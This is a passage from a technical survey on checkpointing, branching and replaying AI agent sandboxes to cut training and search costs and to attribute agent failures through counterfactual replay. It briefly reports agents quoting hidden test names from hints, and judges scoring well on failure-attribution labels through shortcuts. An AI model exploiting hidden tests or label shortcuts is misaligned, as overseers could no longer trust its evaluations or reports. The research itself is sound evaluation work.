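Branching saves a smaller share of tokens than of turns, because the model reads the whole conversation at every turn and a branch starts with a long one. If each turn adds one unit of text, the model reads 1 + 2 + … + 60 = 1,830 units over a 60-turn attempt, including 1,010 in the last 20 turns. It reads 29,280 units if all 16 attempts start from the beginning, but 820 + 16 × 1,010 = 16,980 if they branch after turn 40. Branching therefore saves 62.5% of the turns but only 42% of the text read.

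Model providers reduce this cost with prompt caching, which stores the model's intermediate results for text it has already processed. A branch can use the cache only if its conversation is identical to the original up to the branch point. *Shepherd* (Yu, Chong et al., 2026) describes a system that records an agent's actions and sandbox states in a Git-like history. Its branches keep the earlier conversation unchanged and reuse over 95% of the cached results.

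### Sampling a prefix again or replaying it

The count of 960 turns applies only if the model regenerates every turn of every prefix. A harness can instead replay the recorded commands in a new sandbox and give the model the recorded conversation. Replay uses no model tokens to generate the prefix, but the commands still take time to run. Replay also needs a deterministic environment, in which the same commands always have the same effects.

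Requiring identical command output is too strict a test of whether two sandboxes are in the same state. Liu and colleagues checked how often each of 248 attempts reached a state already saved from another attempt. They found a match for only 2 attempts when they compared full conversations and command outputs, but for 91 when they compared the contents of all files in the workspace. They attribute the low count to harmless differences in the output, such as timestamps, process IDs and temporary directory names.

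Sampling a new prefix costs the most, but a new prefix can avoid a mistake in the old one. Suppose half of all prefixes contain a mistake that makes success impossible, and a continuation from a sound prefix succeeds one time in five. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is then:

| Strategy | Turns | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 16 attempts from the beginning | 960 | 81% |
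| 6 attempts from the beginning | 360 | 47% |
| 16 branches from a random prefix | 360 | 49% |
| 16 branches from a sound prefix | 360 | 97% |

With the same 360 turns, branching from a random prefix is hardly better than starting over. Branching is much more useful if the harness can identify sound prefixes.

Wu and colleagues had an agent make one attempt at a task, then used their system, Crab, to start between one and five branches from a randomly chosen point in it. This used 40.0% fewer tokens with one branch and 64.2% fewer with five than running the prefix again for each branch. These savings are larger than the turn count would suggest. If branch points are spread evenly over an attempt, the average branch reuses half of it, so the saving should stay below 50%. The chosen points may have been late in the attempts, or the early turns may have used more tokens than the later ones.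 A harness that replayed recorded commands would also avoid generating the prefix again, so compared with replay, Crab would save mainly time.

### Six systems on the same search

Dong and colleagues compared save and restore times on six systems that restore both files and processes, by replaying recorded tree searches for fixes to SWE-bench Verified tasks. Each search ran for 30 iterations, went up to 15 steps deep, and needed on average 26.4 saves and 27.8 restores.

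| System | How it saves and restores | Mean save (ms) | Mean restore (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directory copy and replay | Copies the original repository, then repeats the recorded actions | 313 | 14,221 |
| Firecracker with disk snapshots | Saves changed guest memory and disk blocks | 648 | 2,568 |
| CRIU with file copies | Saves changed process memory and copies changed files | 568 | 610 |
| CubeSandbox | Saves changed guest memory and disk blocks | 840 | 644 |
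| E2B | Saves changed guest memory and disk blocks | 1,072 | 425 |
| DeltaBox | Forks a template process and switches file layers | 10.8 | 1.9 |

The replay system copies the repository only once per search, so its save time isn't directly comparable with the others'. The plain Firecracker setup restores slowly because it has to merge a chain of diff snapshots before the guest can start. CubeSandbox and E2B both restore a whole virtual machine, then wait for the agent inside it to respond.

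Dong and colleagues also measured total running time on DeltaBox, E2B and CubeSandbox, using 12 recorded searches by the model Qwen3-Coder-30B. Compared with the time the model and its commands would take without saves or restores, the searches took 1.01–1.02 times as long on DeltaBox, 1.64–1.86 times as long on E2B and 1.74–2.04 times as long on CubeSandbox. DeltaBox restores about 230 times as fast as E2B, but it finished the searches less than twice as fast because the model and the commands take the same time on both systems.

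These ratios also depend on how fast the model replies. Saves and restores took 41.5% of E2B's running time, or about 40 seconds per search at the average speeds in the table. This implies that the model and the commands took only about two seconds per iteration. With a slower model and longer tests, they might take 20 seconds, and a save and a restore in E2B would then add about 7%.

Saves accounted for 71% of E2B's overhead because the agent had to wait for them. A harness can avoid much of this wait by saving while the model generates its reply, as Crab does. In Dong and colleagues' tests, this reduced the average wait for a CRIU save from 568 to 91 milliseconds. The wait for a restore is harder to avoid because the next action can't start until the sandbox is ready.

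### Memory and storage for old branch points

Sixteen branches that start at the same time can share one saved copy, but a deep search needs a separate copy for each earlier turn. In DeltaBox, these copies are frozen template processes. Each step changes an average of 12.2% of memory, so after 28 checkpoints these processes should hold old pages totaling about 3.4 times the original memory (28 × 12.2%). Adding the running process brings the total to 4.4 times, close to the 4.7-fold growth that Dong and colleagues measured.

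Evicting frozen processes only makes later restores slower, because their CRIU images remain. Deleting the images too is riskier, even for states the search hasn't visited recently. If the search algorithm still ranks a deleted state highly, it may select it repeatedly, and each failed restore uses up an iteration. DeltaBox therefore deletes only states that the search can no longer select.

DeltaBox has an optional setting that speeds up restores by copying shared pages in the background after a fork. This spares the process a short delay at its first write to each page, but the processes then no longer share memory, and usage rises more than fivefold. The setting also marks all the copied pages as changed, so the next CRIU save has to write the full memory. Dong and colleagues leave it off by default because the delays are short compared with the time that model replies and commands take.

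Disk use also grows quickly if each save includes a full copy of memory. Full snapshots of a 2 GiB microVM after each of 117 turns would take 234 GiB for a single attempt. Incremental snapshots need less, and a harness that saves only changed files can often store a turn in a few kilobytes. Yu and colleagues measured about 10 KB per fork in Shepherd with a 5.8 GB image, compared with 8.3 GB for a full copy of the same filesystem.

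### When GPUs wait for sandboxes

In reinforcement learning, slow sandboxes can leave expensive GPUs idle. In synchronous training, the harness creates the sandboxes, the model generates the attempts, and the training program updates the model, with each stage waiting for the previous one. Dong and colleagues calculate the share of a training step during which the GPUs are busy as

U = (T_gen + T_train) / (T_sandbox + T_gen + T_train)

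where the three times are for generating attempts, updating the model and creating sandboxes. They measured these times for a 7-billion-parameter model with 16 and 64 parallel attempts. The GPUs would be busy for 95–97% of the step with DeltaBox, 66–67% with E2B and 47–57% with CubeSandbox.

Their generation times were much shorter than those of real agents, which makes sandbox creation look more important than it usually is. With 64 attempts, their figures imply that E2B took only about 3.5 seconds longer per step than DeltaBox. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which describes a training system used at Alibaba, profiled training on SWE-bench tasks with an 8-billion-parameter model. A step took 366 seconds on average, of which 54% went to generation, 23% to updating the model and 15% to starting the environments. An extra 3.5 seconds would be about 1% of such a step.

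The 15% is a more promising target. It amounts to about 55 seconds per step, which the harness spends downloading Docker images and launching containers. Any system that copies a prepared sandbox, including E2B, could avoid much of this. In steps where environments failed, the average rose to 513 seconds, and starting environments took 78% of the time for generating attempts. Gao and colleagues saw such failures in about one step in ten on Alibaba's production systems.

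Asynchronous training softens the cost of slow sandboxes by using separate GPUs for generating attempts and updating the model. The updates can then continue with finished attempts while the harness prepares new sandboxes. In return, the model learns from attempts that an older version of it produced. Dong and colleagues express this age, called staleness, as the number of updates since the attempts began:

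S = (T_sandbox + T_gen) / T_train

With 64 attempts, the staleness of the training data (S) was 0.81 updates for DeltaBox, 1.58 for E2B and 2.71 for CubeSandbox, so only DeltaBox stayed below the target of one update. With 16 attempts, updates were quicker and all three exceeded the target. Slow sandboxes therefore still hamper asynchronous training, but by making the training data older instead of leaving GPUs idle.

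RollArt caps staleness and lets each attempt run at its own speed, so one slow sandbox doesn't delay the others. Its training steps were 2.05 times as fast as those of a synchronous system. RollArt also assigns different tasks to different types of GPU and scores attempts on separate machines, so asynchronous training accounts for only part of this gain.

### Comparing branches from the same state

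Branching can also make each attempt more informative for training. GRPO compares whole attempts at a task, so it can penalise a good decision at turn 41 because of a mistake at turn 3. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Branching Policy Optimization*, instead compare several continuations from the same saved state. If K continuations receive the scores G₁ to G_K, continuation k gets the advantage

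Aₖ = Gₖ − (the average score of the other K − 1 continuations)

Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of four continuations passes the tests, it gets an advantage of 1, and each of the others gets −1/3. Because all four started from the same state, the difference in results can't come from their prefix.

He et al. prove that comparing continuations from the same state makes the advantages less noisy. The variance of the scores has two parts, one from differences between prefixes and one from differences between continuations of the same prefix, and the comparison removes the first. Suppose half of all prefixes lead to success 80% of the time and the other half never do. The total variance of the scores is 0.24, and 0.16 of it comes from differences between prefixes, so the comparison removes two-thirds of the variance.

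Their method branches where the model is least certain about its next action. They compared this rule with two others by training a 7-billion-parameter model with each and testing it on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Its success rate was 67.8% when training branched at the most uncertain steps, 64.5% at random steps and 60.8% at the least uncertain ones. When the model is almost sure what to do next, the branches take nearly the same action, so there is little to compare.

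On SWE-bench Verified, the trained model solved 29.8% of the tasks, compared with 24.0% for GRPO. Saving a container took 1.92 seconds and an average attempt took 182 seconds, so the saves added only 4.2% to the attempt time. In the two simpler environments, they added 0.6% and 2.4%. The model reached GRPO's final SWE-bench result after 47.6 hours of training, compared with 74.1 hours for GRPO. These attempts had at most 25 tool calls, so the results don't show how well uncertainty identifies useful branch points in attempts with hundreds of turns.

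In Shepherd, a second model, called a meta-agent, supervises the agent and chooses the branch points. It can stop, rewind or fork the agent's work. A fork takes 134–143 milliseconds, compared with 658–725 milliseconds for `docker commit`, and the time hardly depends on image size. Yu and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on branches the meta-agent had chosen, and it scored 5.2 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2 than with GRPO.

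Shepherd also uses branching to test changes to an agent's instructions or code. It finds the first turn at which a change would affect the agent's behaviour and runs only the part after that turn. This took up to 58% less time than existing methods for improving agents automatically.

### Learning from a failed attempt

SPROUT, Liu and colleagues' October 2026 system for long coding tasks, chooses branch points based on why an attempt failed. In these tasks the right branch point could be any turn, so SPROUT has to save after every turn, and saving memory each time would take too much storage.

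SPROUT doesn't need to save the microVM's memory because it bans background processes. Each shell command has to finish before the next one starts, so at the end of a turn, everything that later commands need is on the microVM's disk or in the conversation. SPROUT saves only the disk blocks that changed, and a restore boots a new microVM from the saved disk. In the running example, the agent would have to start the web server, test it and stop it within a single command. SPROUT couldn't be used for a task that requires a service to stay running between turns.

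SPROUT then works as follows:

1. The agent makes one attempt, and the task's tests check the result.
2. If the attempt fails, the same model reads the transcript and the test results, and writes an analysis of what went wrong.
3. The model picks up to four branch points and writes the first turn of each new continuation.
4. The harness restores the disk and the conversation, runs that turn, and lets the agent continue without further help.
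5. If all the branches fail, the model analyses them too and plans up to three more.

The search stops as soon as a branch passes. Liu and colleagues tested this search on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks, and compared it with four independent attempts at each task.

| Model | One attempt | Solved in four attempts | Solved by SPROUT | Tokens, four attempts (millions) | Tokens, SPROUT (millions) |
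|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% | 8,673 | 4,123 |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 92.0% | 98.2% | 4,614 | 1,492 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.5% | 82.3% | 90.3% | 6,109 | 2,538 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.9% | 78.8% | 82.3% | 7,487 | 3,897 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 42.5% | 68.1% | 85.8% | 1,409 | 652 |

With every model, SPROUT solved more tasks than four independent attempts and used 32–52% as many tokens. But the comparison favours SPROUT, which uses the test results to plan its branches, while the independent attempts get no feedback. SPROUT can also try a task up to eight times instead of four, and it stops after a success, while all four independent attempts run even if the first one passes.

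Stopping early explains a good part of the token saving. GPT-5.6 Luna made four attempts at each of the 113 tasks, or 452 in total. If the harness had stopped at the first success on each task, it would have needed about 250 to 310 attempts to solve the same tasks.

Liu and colleagues also tested other ways to choose branch points on DeepSWE with Qwen3.8-27B. Branching where the model was uncertain solved 71.7% of the tasks, the same as four independent attempts. It used 29% fewer steps but only 1% fewer tokens, which fits the earlier point that late turns use more tokens. Shepherd's method solved 67.3%. Liu and colleagues say that Shepherd restores only the agent's workspace, while Yu and colleagues say its forks also include processes.

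### Rollback without guidance

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of restoring an earlier state on its own by removing parts of SPROUT and running the rest on DeepSWE with GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Version | Tasks solved | Branches used |
|---|---|---|
| Full SPROUT | 85.8% | 325 |
| Rollback without a written first turn | 49.6% | 183 |
| Branches planned without detailed test results | 53.1% | 153 |

Rollback alone solved 49.6% of the tasks. Liu and colleagues give two baselines for this model, so the size of the improvement depends on which one is used. The 42.5% in the earlier table is the average of four separate runs over all tasks. The 46.0%, or 52 of 113 tasks, comes from the single run whose failed attempts they branched from in a related experiment. If the versions in this table also started from that run, 46.0% is the right comparison, and rollback alone solved 4 of the 61 remaining tasks,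 while full SPROUT solved 45 of them.

Full SPROUT used more branches, so it had more chances to succeed, but this can't explain most of the gap. On the same assumption, full SPROUT solved one more task for every 7 branches, while rollback alone solved one more for every 46.

Rollback alone, with about three branches per failed task, also solved fewer tasks than three further independent attempts at each task, which raised the share solved to 68.1%. A branch keeps the agent's earlier files and conversation, including any wrong idea about the bug, so without new information the model is likely to continue with the same approach. In this test, the model had the detailed test results when it chose where to branch, but the agent that continued from there didn't receive them.

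The written first turn passes on some of that information. Liu and colleagues write the guidance as if it were the agent's own reasoning, follow it with real commands, and don't allow it to mention other branches or hidden tests. They chose this over sending the agent a message with a hint because agents tended to repeat the hint or quote hidden test names from it.

New information also matters more than the number of branches. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna up to eight branches per failed task and split them into rounds, with a new analysis after each round.

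| Rounds × branches per round | Tasks solved | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 8 | 76.1% | 745 |
| 2 × 4 | 85.8% | 674 |
| 4 × 2 | 89.4% | 567 |
| 8 × 1 | 91.2% | 526 |

With a single round, increasing the number of branches from 4 to 32 raised the share of solved tasks only from 75.2% to 77.9% but more than tripled the tokens used. The token counts for single rounds are somewhat too high because they include the tokens used to plan all 32 branches. Eight rounds of one branch solved the most tasks with the fewest tokens, but each round has to wait for the previous one to finish, so running several branches at once may still be better when speed matters.

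### Training on the branches

Liu and colleagues also used SPROUT to train Qwen3.8-27B. For each task, the model makes two attempts from the beginning, and the harness adds three branches from each. Standard GRPO starts all eight attempts from the beginning. If the branch points lie halfway through on average, SPROUT requires the work of 2 + 6 × ½ = 5 full attempts instead of 8, or 37.5% less. The measured time per training step fell by 39.5%, from 3.77 to 2.28 hours.

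Branching also helps with tasks that the model can't yet solve. If all eight attempts fail, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from, and the work is wasted. When both of SPROUT's initial attempts fail, the model analyses them and writes a first turn for each branch, as in the search. If a branch succeeds, training rewards that turn as if the model had thought of it without help. The training text leaves out the analysis, so the model has to learn to make the correction from what it would normally see.

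| Benchmark | Before training | After GRPO | After SPROUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | 62.7% | 74.5% | 84.3% |
| DeepSWE | 37.2% | 33.6% | 40.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 49.4% | 39.3% | 64.0% |

These results are a fairer test than the search results, because the trained models worked under the benchmarks' official rules, without SPROUT's analysis of failed attempts. But GRPO made the model worse on two of the three benchmarks, which accounts for part of SPROUT's lead over it. SPROUT scored higher than the untrained model by 21.6 points on SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard, 14.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 3.5 on DeepSWE. The DeepSWE gain is only four of 113 tasks and could be due to chance.

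## When does a replayed branch show what would have happened?

A training system can reward a branch that succeeds without knowing why it did. Explaining a failure takes more, because someone has to find out whether the attempt would have gone better if the agent had acted differently. Suppose the agent in the running example edited `views.py` in turn 5 without running the tests first, and the attempt failed. A harness can check whether skipping the tests mattered:

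1. It restores the state s from just before turn 5, both the sandbox and the conversation.
2. It runs the tests (action b) in place of the recorded edit (action a) and adds their output to the conversation.
3. It lets the same model continue to the end without help.
4. It scores the result with the task's own checks.
5. It repeats this many times for b and equally often for a.

The effect of b compared with a is the difference in expected score:

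Δ = E[G | s, b] − E[G | s, a]

G is the final score, and E is the average over all the ways the attempt could continue. In reinforcement learning, these averages are the action values Q(s, b) and Q(s, a). Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of methods for dividing credit among an agent's actions, points out that Δ depends on the whole procedure. Changing the alternative action, switching models or extending the time limit would change the effect.

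The recorded attempt is a biased estimate of the original action's average outcome, because the harness selected it for having failed. In *ReplayRCA*, a benchmark that tests how well models diagnose failed runs, Canale and Soulis (2026) restarted failed runs at random steps with the agent's original action, and 27.7% of these continuations succeeded without any correction. ReplayRCA therefore takes the success rate of the proposed correction and subtracts the success rate of the original action at the same step, which it calls a placebo.

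### Five conditions

The comparison measures Δ only under certain conditions.

| Condition | Example of a violation | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The restore covers everything that later commands depend on | The web server is missing | The model spends turns on repairs that the original attempt didn't need |
| The branches can't affect each other | Both install packages in the same directory | One branch passes its tests with the other's package |
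| The outside world is unchanged | The branches for a have used up the rate limit | The branches for b fail for lack of requests |
| The context matches the restored environment | The conversation mentions an earlier failure | The model knows more than it did the first time |
| The same policy continues | The provider has updated the model | The difference includes the effect of the update |

A damaged restore doesn't always invalidate the comparison. If a and b both start from a sandbox without the web server, the difference between them is still a real effect, but in a sandbox without the server. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, therefore call for a separate comparison between the restored sandbox and the original run. In Wu and colleagues' crash tests, for example, the live model drifted away from the original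 run after an incomplete restore.

An alternative action can also introduce outside advice. ReplayRCA deletes free text from the new action, such as the stated reason for a refund, so that the diagnosing model can't pass instructions to the agent through it. The first turns that SPROUT writes for its branches do include such advice, so a branch's success doesn't measure the effect of the new action alone.

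Transcripts can't replace the restore, however many of them there are. Zhang proves this with an abstract example, which the web server can make concrete. Suppose the server is stuck in half of all attempts, the transcript doesn't show which half, and the agent happens to restart the server in exactly those attempts. Every attempt succeeds. Two explanations fit:

- A stuck server needs the restart, and restarting a healthy one does no harm. Always restarting would then succeed 50 percentage points more often than never restarting.
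- A stuck server recovers by itself, and restarting a healthy one breaks it. Always restarting would then succeed 50 points less often.

The transcripts and scores are identical in both cases, so analyzing them can't show even whether restarting helps or hurts. A harness can distinguish the two cases by restoring the sandbox and trying both actions.

### The average and the single occasion

Δ describes what tends to happen after b. It doesn't say whether this particular attempt would have succeeded.

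Suppose a package manager downloads from one of two mirrors, North or South, which it picks at random. The agent installed version 1 of a library, which works only from North, but the download came from South and the attempt failed. Version 2 would also have failed if it works only from North, but would have succeeded if it works only from South. In either case, each version succeeds half the time over many runs, so Δ, the difference between their success rates, is zero and doesn't show whether version 2 would have worked in this attempt. To find out, the harness has to install version 2 with the download coming from South again.

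Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, write this idea as

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, uₜ)

where u contains all the chance in the environment and f has none. The single-occasion question is what f gives for action b with the same u. They use the answer in training, to separate an action's effect from luck, and they note that several different functions f can produce the same distribution of outcomes. For their purpose any of them will do, because each gives a correct average. For blaming one action in one attempt, the choice matters, as the two mirrors show.

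In a sandbox, f is real software, so a harness that restores every source of randomness can run f instead of estimating it. For example, *Interphyre*, the physics simulator in *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), repeats the original run exactly after a restore unless the researcher changes something. Any difference between two branches therefore comes from that change.

Language models add their own randomness when they pick each token, the piece of text generated at each step. The Gumbel-max trick picks a token by adding a random number to each candidate's log-probability and taking the highest total. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) infers which random numbers could have produced an existing text, then reuses them to generate the alternative text. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) justifies using this trick with a property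 called counterfactual stability, which means that the original token changes only if its probability fell relative to another token's. This is a reasonable assumption about what it means to keep the randomness the same, but no number of ordinary runs could confirm it.

### Shared seeds and their limits

Sharing random numbers also makes the average cheaper to estimate. The variance of the difference between two scores is

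Var(G_b − G_a) = Var(G_b) + Var(G_a) − 2 Cov(G_a, G_b)

If the same random numbers tend to help or hurt both actions, the covariance between their outcomes is positive and the estimated difference is less noisy. Zhang shows that sharing random numbers changes only the precision of the estimate, not the effect being estimated, provided each branch on its own still follows the intended random distribution. Each pair of branches also needs a new seed.

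A restored branch can draw different random numbers from the original run even when both use the same seed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a benchmark where tool calls fail at random, with a fixed script in place of the language model. They saved 24 states, restored each one into five new processes with the original seed, and compared the results with the run that had continued without a restore. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of calls failed, and in 20 when 20% did. The original process had already drawn some random numbers before the save, while the copies started again at the beginning of the sequence. Once the snapshot included the position in the sequence, every difference disappeared. A snapshot of the whole process memory would include that position, so the duplicated random state that causes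 trouble in cloned virtual machines is useful here.

Even if the branches start at the right position in the sequence, they stop matching as soon as one of them draws an extra number. Threads that share one sequence cause a similar problem, because which thread gets which number depends on the operating system's timing. The benchmark's own runner shares one sequence among its threads, so Pakhomov and Nijkamp used a single thread.

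A language model's output can vary even when the seed is fixed. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. On a GPU, the order can depend on which other requests the server is processing at the same time. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this difference can change which one the model picks, and the outputs of the two runs diverge from there.

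*Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) measured how much this matters on school mathematics problems. At points where the model had almost chosen a different token, the experiment compared continuations from the original token with continuations from the alternative. It ran this comparison three times with the same seeds. The first two runs resumed from the model's stored intermediate results, and the third fed the text in again from the beginning.

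In 9–23% of the cases where any pass had found an effect, the two identical passes disagreed on whether the token had helped, hurt or made no difference. Feeding the text in again raised the disagreement by 14–28 percentage points. Most changes were between "no difference" and a small effect, and they roughly cancelled out. With software that always adds numbers in the same order, all three passes gave identical results.

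A harness that runs its own model can use such software, but one that calls a remote model usually can't. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with identical seeds to a remote model, and the replies differed in all four comparisons. A server they controlled reproduced all 34 calls. Four comparisons are very few, and the provider may have ignored the seed. Whatever the cause, a harness that calls such a model can estimate Δ from many runs but can't replay the single occasion.

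### Sixteen runs are too few

Suppose the harness runs 16 continuations after each action. Ten succeed when the agent runs the tests first, and six succeed when it starts with the edit. The estimated effect is 10/16 − 6/16 = 0.25. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

SE = √(0.625 × 0.375/16 + 0.375 × 0.625/16) ≈ 0.17

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from −0.09 to 0.59. It includes zero, so these runs don't show an effect, but they don't rule out a large one. If both actions succeeded half the time, two groups of 16 would still differ by four or more successes in over a fifth of comparisons.

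With 100 runs per action and the same success rates, the standard error falls to about 0.07 and the interval runs from 0.12 to 0.38, which shows an effect. About 60 runs per action would give an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of this size.

Searching many turns for the decisive one makes chance differences more likely to mislead. If a harness tests 40 turns with 16 runs per action and none of the turns matters, the largest apparent effect will still typically be almost 0.4. The harness should therefore retest the turn with the largest effect, using new runs. Matteson found the same problem with tokens. In the main test, the sets of important tokens from two identical passes had an overlap of 0.84, where 1 means the same set. Feeding the text in again reduced the overlap to 0.68.

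Averaging over many tasks also helps. ReplayRCA runs only five continuations per action, so for a single failure, even five successes with one action and one with another would be a borderline result. Over 62 failures, the 95% interval for a model's average extends about 10 points in each direction.

### Repeating the same action

Before comparing different actions, a harness can run a null test, in which it restores the same state twice, repeats the same action in both copies and measures how often the results differ. Any difference comes from the restore, the environment or the model.

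Running the null test with a fixed script first makes the cause of a difference easier to find. Since the script doesn't vary, any difference in the outputs or final files comes from the sandbox or its restore. The harness should also compare the copies with the original run. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's test, all five copies had the same wrong random numbers, so comparing them only with each other would not have revealed the error.

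The final score was the same in every run because the script retried failed calls until they worked, so checking only the score would also have missed the fault. A language model might instead change its plan after a failed call, but the experiment didn't test that.

The null test can also reveal that a restore did nothing. In AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into place, but the program kept using the old databases in memory and reported no error. They noticed only because they compared fingerprints of the restored and original data.

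With a live model, the copies will usually differ in their wording and commands, so the harness compares success rates instead, which takes as many runs as any other comparison. A clean null test also covers only the state that its commands used. For example, it won't detect a missing background service if nothing in the test contacts that service.

### From local access to credit assignment

*Efficient Local Planning with Linear Function Approximation* (Yin, Hao and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of simulator access in reinforcement learning. With online access, a learner can only start from the beginning. With random access, it can start from any state it can describe, but many of those states are impossible. For example, arbitrary coordinates for a robot arm may put one object inside another. With local access, it can return to any state it has already visited, which requires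 only saved checkpoints. In these terms, a container image gives an agent harness online access, and a snapshot after every turn gives it local access. Liu and colleagues describe local access as SPROUT's central capability.

According to *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023), most learning algorithms did not use a simulator's ability to return to an earlier state. One exception was the "vine" variant of the training method TRPO (2015), which ran several continuations from the same intermediate state to estimate how good that state was.

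*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) tests Go-Explore, a method that uses local access to search, on Atari games. Go-Explore keeps an archive of visited states, restores a promising one, explores from there with random actions and adds any new states it finds. Ordinary exploration often fails to get back to a distant state because its random actions take it off course on the way. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are very rare, Go-Explore scored 43,791 points, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method.

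One successful path doesn't show that its actions usually work. Go-Explore finds its paths using exact restores, so they may depend on the game reacting exactly the same way again. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore added a phase that trains a policy on the best paths while the game varies at random. Similarly, if a coding agent finds one passing branch among a hundred, that branch may have passed by luck.

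*VinePPO* applied the vine method to language models. It credits each reasoning step with the estimated value after the step minus the estimated value before it. Most steps in mathematical solutions changed the chance of success little or not at all. The usual approach, which trains a second network to predict these values, was barely better than chance at ranking alternative steps.

VinePPO returns to a state by feeding the text in again, so Matteson's results apply to it. The errors roughly cancel out, so training on many averaged estimates should suffer little, but a claim about one token could easily be wrong. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* found that returning to the step the model identified as wrong trained it better than returning to random steps. However, a step can be a useful place to branch without being the cause of the failure.

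### Changing what the agent has read

A replay can also keep the environment fixed and change the conversation. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) removes one of ten documents from an agent's search results, keeps everything before that point and lets the agent continue. If the model's replies vary between runs, the experiment needs a control in which the document stays. Otherwise, a difference due to chance could look like an effect of removing the document.

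Pakhomov and Nijkamp list four such changes: correcting past errors, attributing the same text to someone else, replacing the history with harmless filler of equal length, and adding an error. They cite an experiment that moved a model's own wrong claims, word for word, into messages from users or tools. The model then explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often.

However, correcting the conversation can make it inconsistent with the files. If the agent's mistake also damaged the repository, the corrected history contains no cause for the damage, and the agent faces a combination that would never arise in practice. To measure the mistake's total effect, the harness has to restore the state from before it happened. If the goal is to measure only the effect of remembering the mistake, the harness should keep the damaged files in both branches, even though this makes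 the branch with the corrected conversation artificial.

### Locating an agent's mistake

Developers often ask another language model, called a judge, to read a failed run and name the step that caused the failure. ReplayRCA tests such a diagnosis by rerunning the task with one action changed. Its agents issue refunds and adjust stock in the simulated back office of an online shop. The diagnosing model reads the failed run and proposes one replacement action. The harness then repeats all earlier actions from the start, checks that every output is identical to the original, runs the replacement action and lets the agent continue.

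On the 62 failures, the best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo. No difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In one 44-step run, the outcome depended heavily on which step was changed. The agent had sent a customer an incomplete email in step 43. Seven models proposed corrected emails that led to success in all five continuations, compared with one of five for the placebo. Another model changed a refund one step earlier, and none of its continuations succeeded, although three of five had succeeded with the original refund.

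Canale and Soulis also scored the models in the usual way, by agreement with a label, which in this case was the step that most other models had chosen. GPT-6 Astra came first on this score but eighth on repairs. Even a successful repair doesn't prove that the chosen step was the original mistake, since a later action can sometimes make up for an earlier error.

Replay is unusually reliable in this setting because the shop is deterministic and the researchers kept only failures in which the agent rarely recovered when they restarted it at an early step. Their results are weaker evidence about failures that depend on luck or on outside services.

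### Judges where replay is impossible

Replay can check a judge's verdicts only where a harness can restore the state. A judge that passes this check may still be unreliable where the state can't be restored, because those cases may be of a different kind.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, used replay to search 596 failed customer-service runs for a point of no return, the first database change after which even the correct actions could no longer reach the goal. Only 66 runs (11.1%) had one. In most of the others, the agent had stopped too early and the goal was still within reach. The share with a point of no return ranged from about 2% for shop customers to nearly 40% for airline customers.

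For runs without such a point, the label is by convention the step where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end. Always choosing the last step, without reading the run, therefore matched 67–96% of the labels across the tests. On the failures that replay could confirm, this rule did little better than chance. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found similar shortcuts in several benchmarks. In one of them, the last step containing any reasoning was the labelled error 99.7% of the time. A judge could score well on such labels without being able to find the cause of a failure.

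A judge's accuracy on the replayable cases only loosely limits what its overall accuracy could be. If a judge is correct on 90% of the 11.1% of failures that replay can confirm, and nothing is known about the rest, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 10% to 99%. Narrowing this range requires assuming that the other failures are similar to the replayable ones, but in this data they are mostly different.

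A judge that does well on one task may do worse on another, even with the same runs. In ReplayRCA, models also watched runs step by step and intervened once, before an irreversible action, without knowing whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol improved the success rate by 45.2 points when it diagnosed finished runs but by only 30.6 when it watched live. Three other models showed no clear difference between the two tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol tended to intervene early by making the agent read something, and the agent could still repeat its mistake afterward.

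Evaluators can test the assumption by running some payment or email tasks on copies of those services, where the tasks can be replayed. They could show the judge only the transcript and check its verdicts by replay. They could also tune the judge on one type of failure, such as harmful actions, and test it on another, such as early stops. If the judge stayed accurate in both tests, evaluators would have some reason to trust it on similar tasks with real services. Copies still don't reproduce how real people respond to a payment or an email. When a case depends on those responses, Zhang would class the judge's verdict as a prediction rather than a measured effect.
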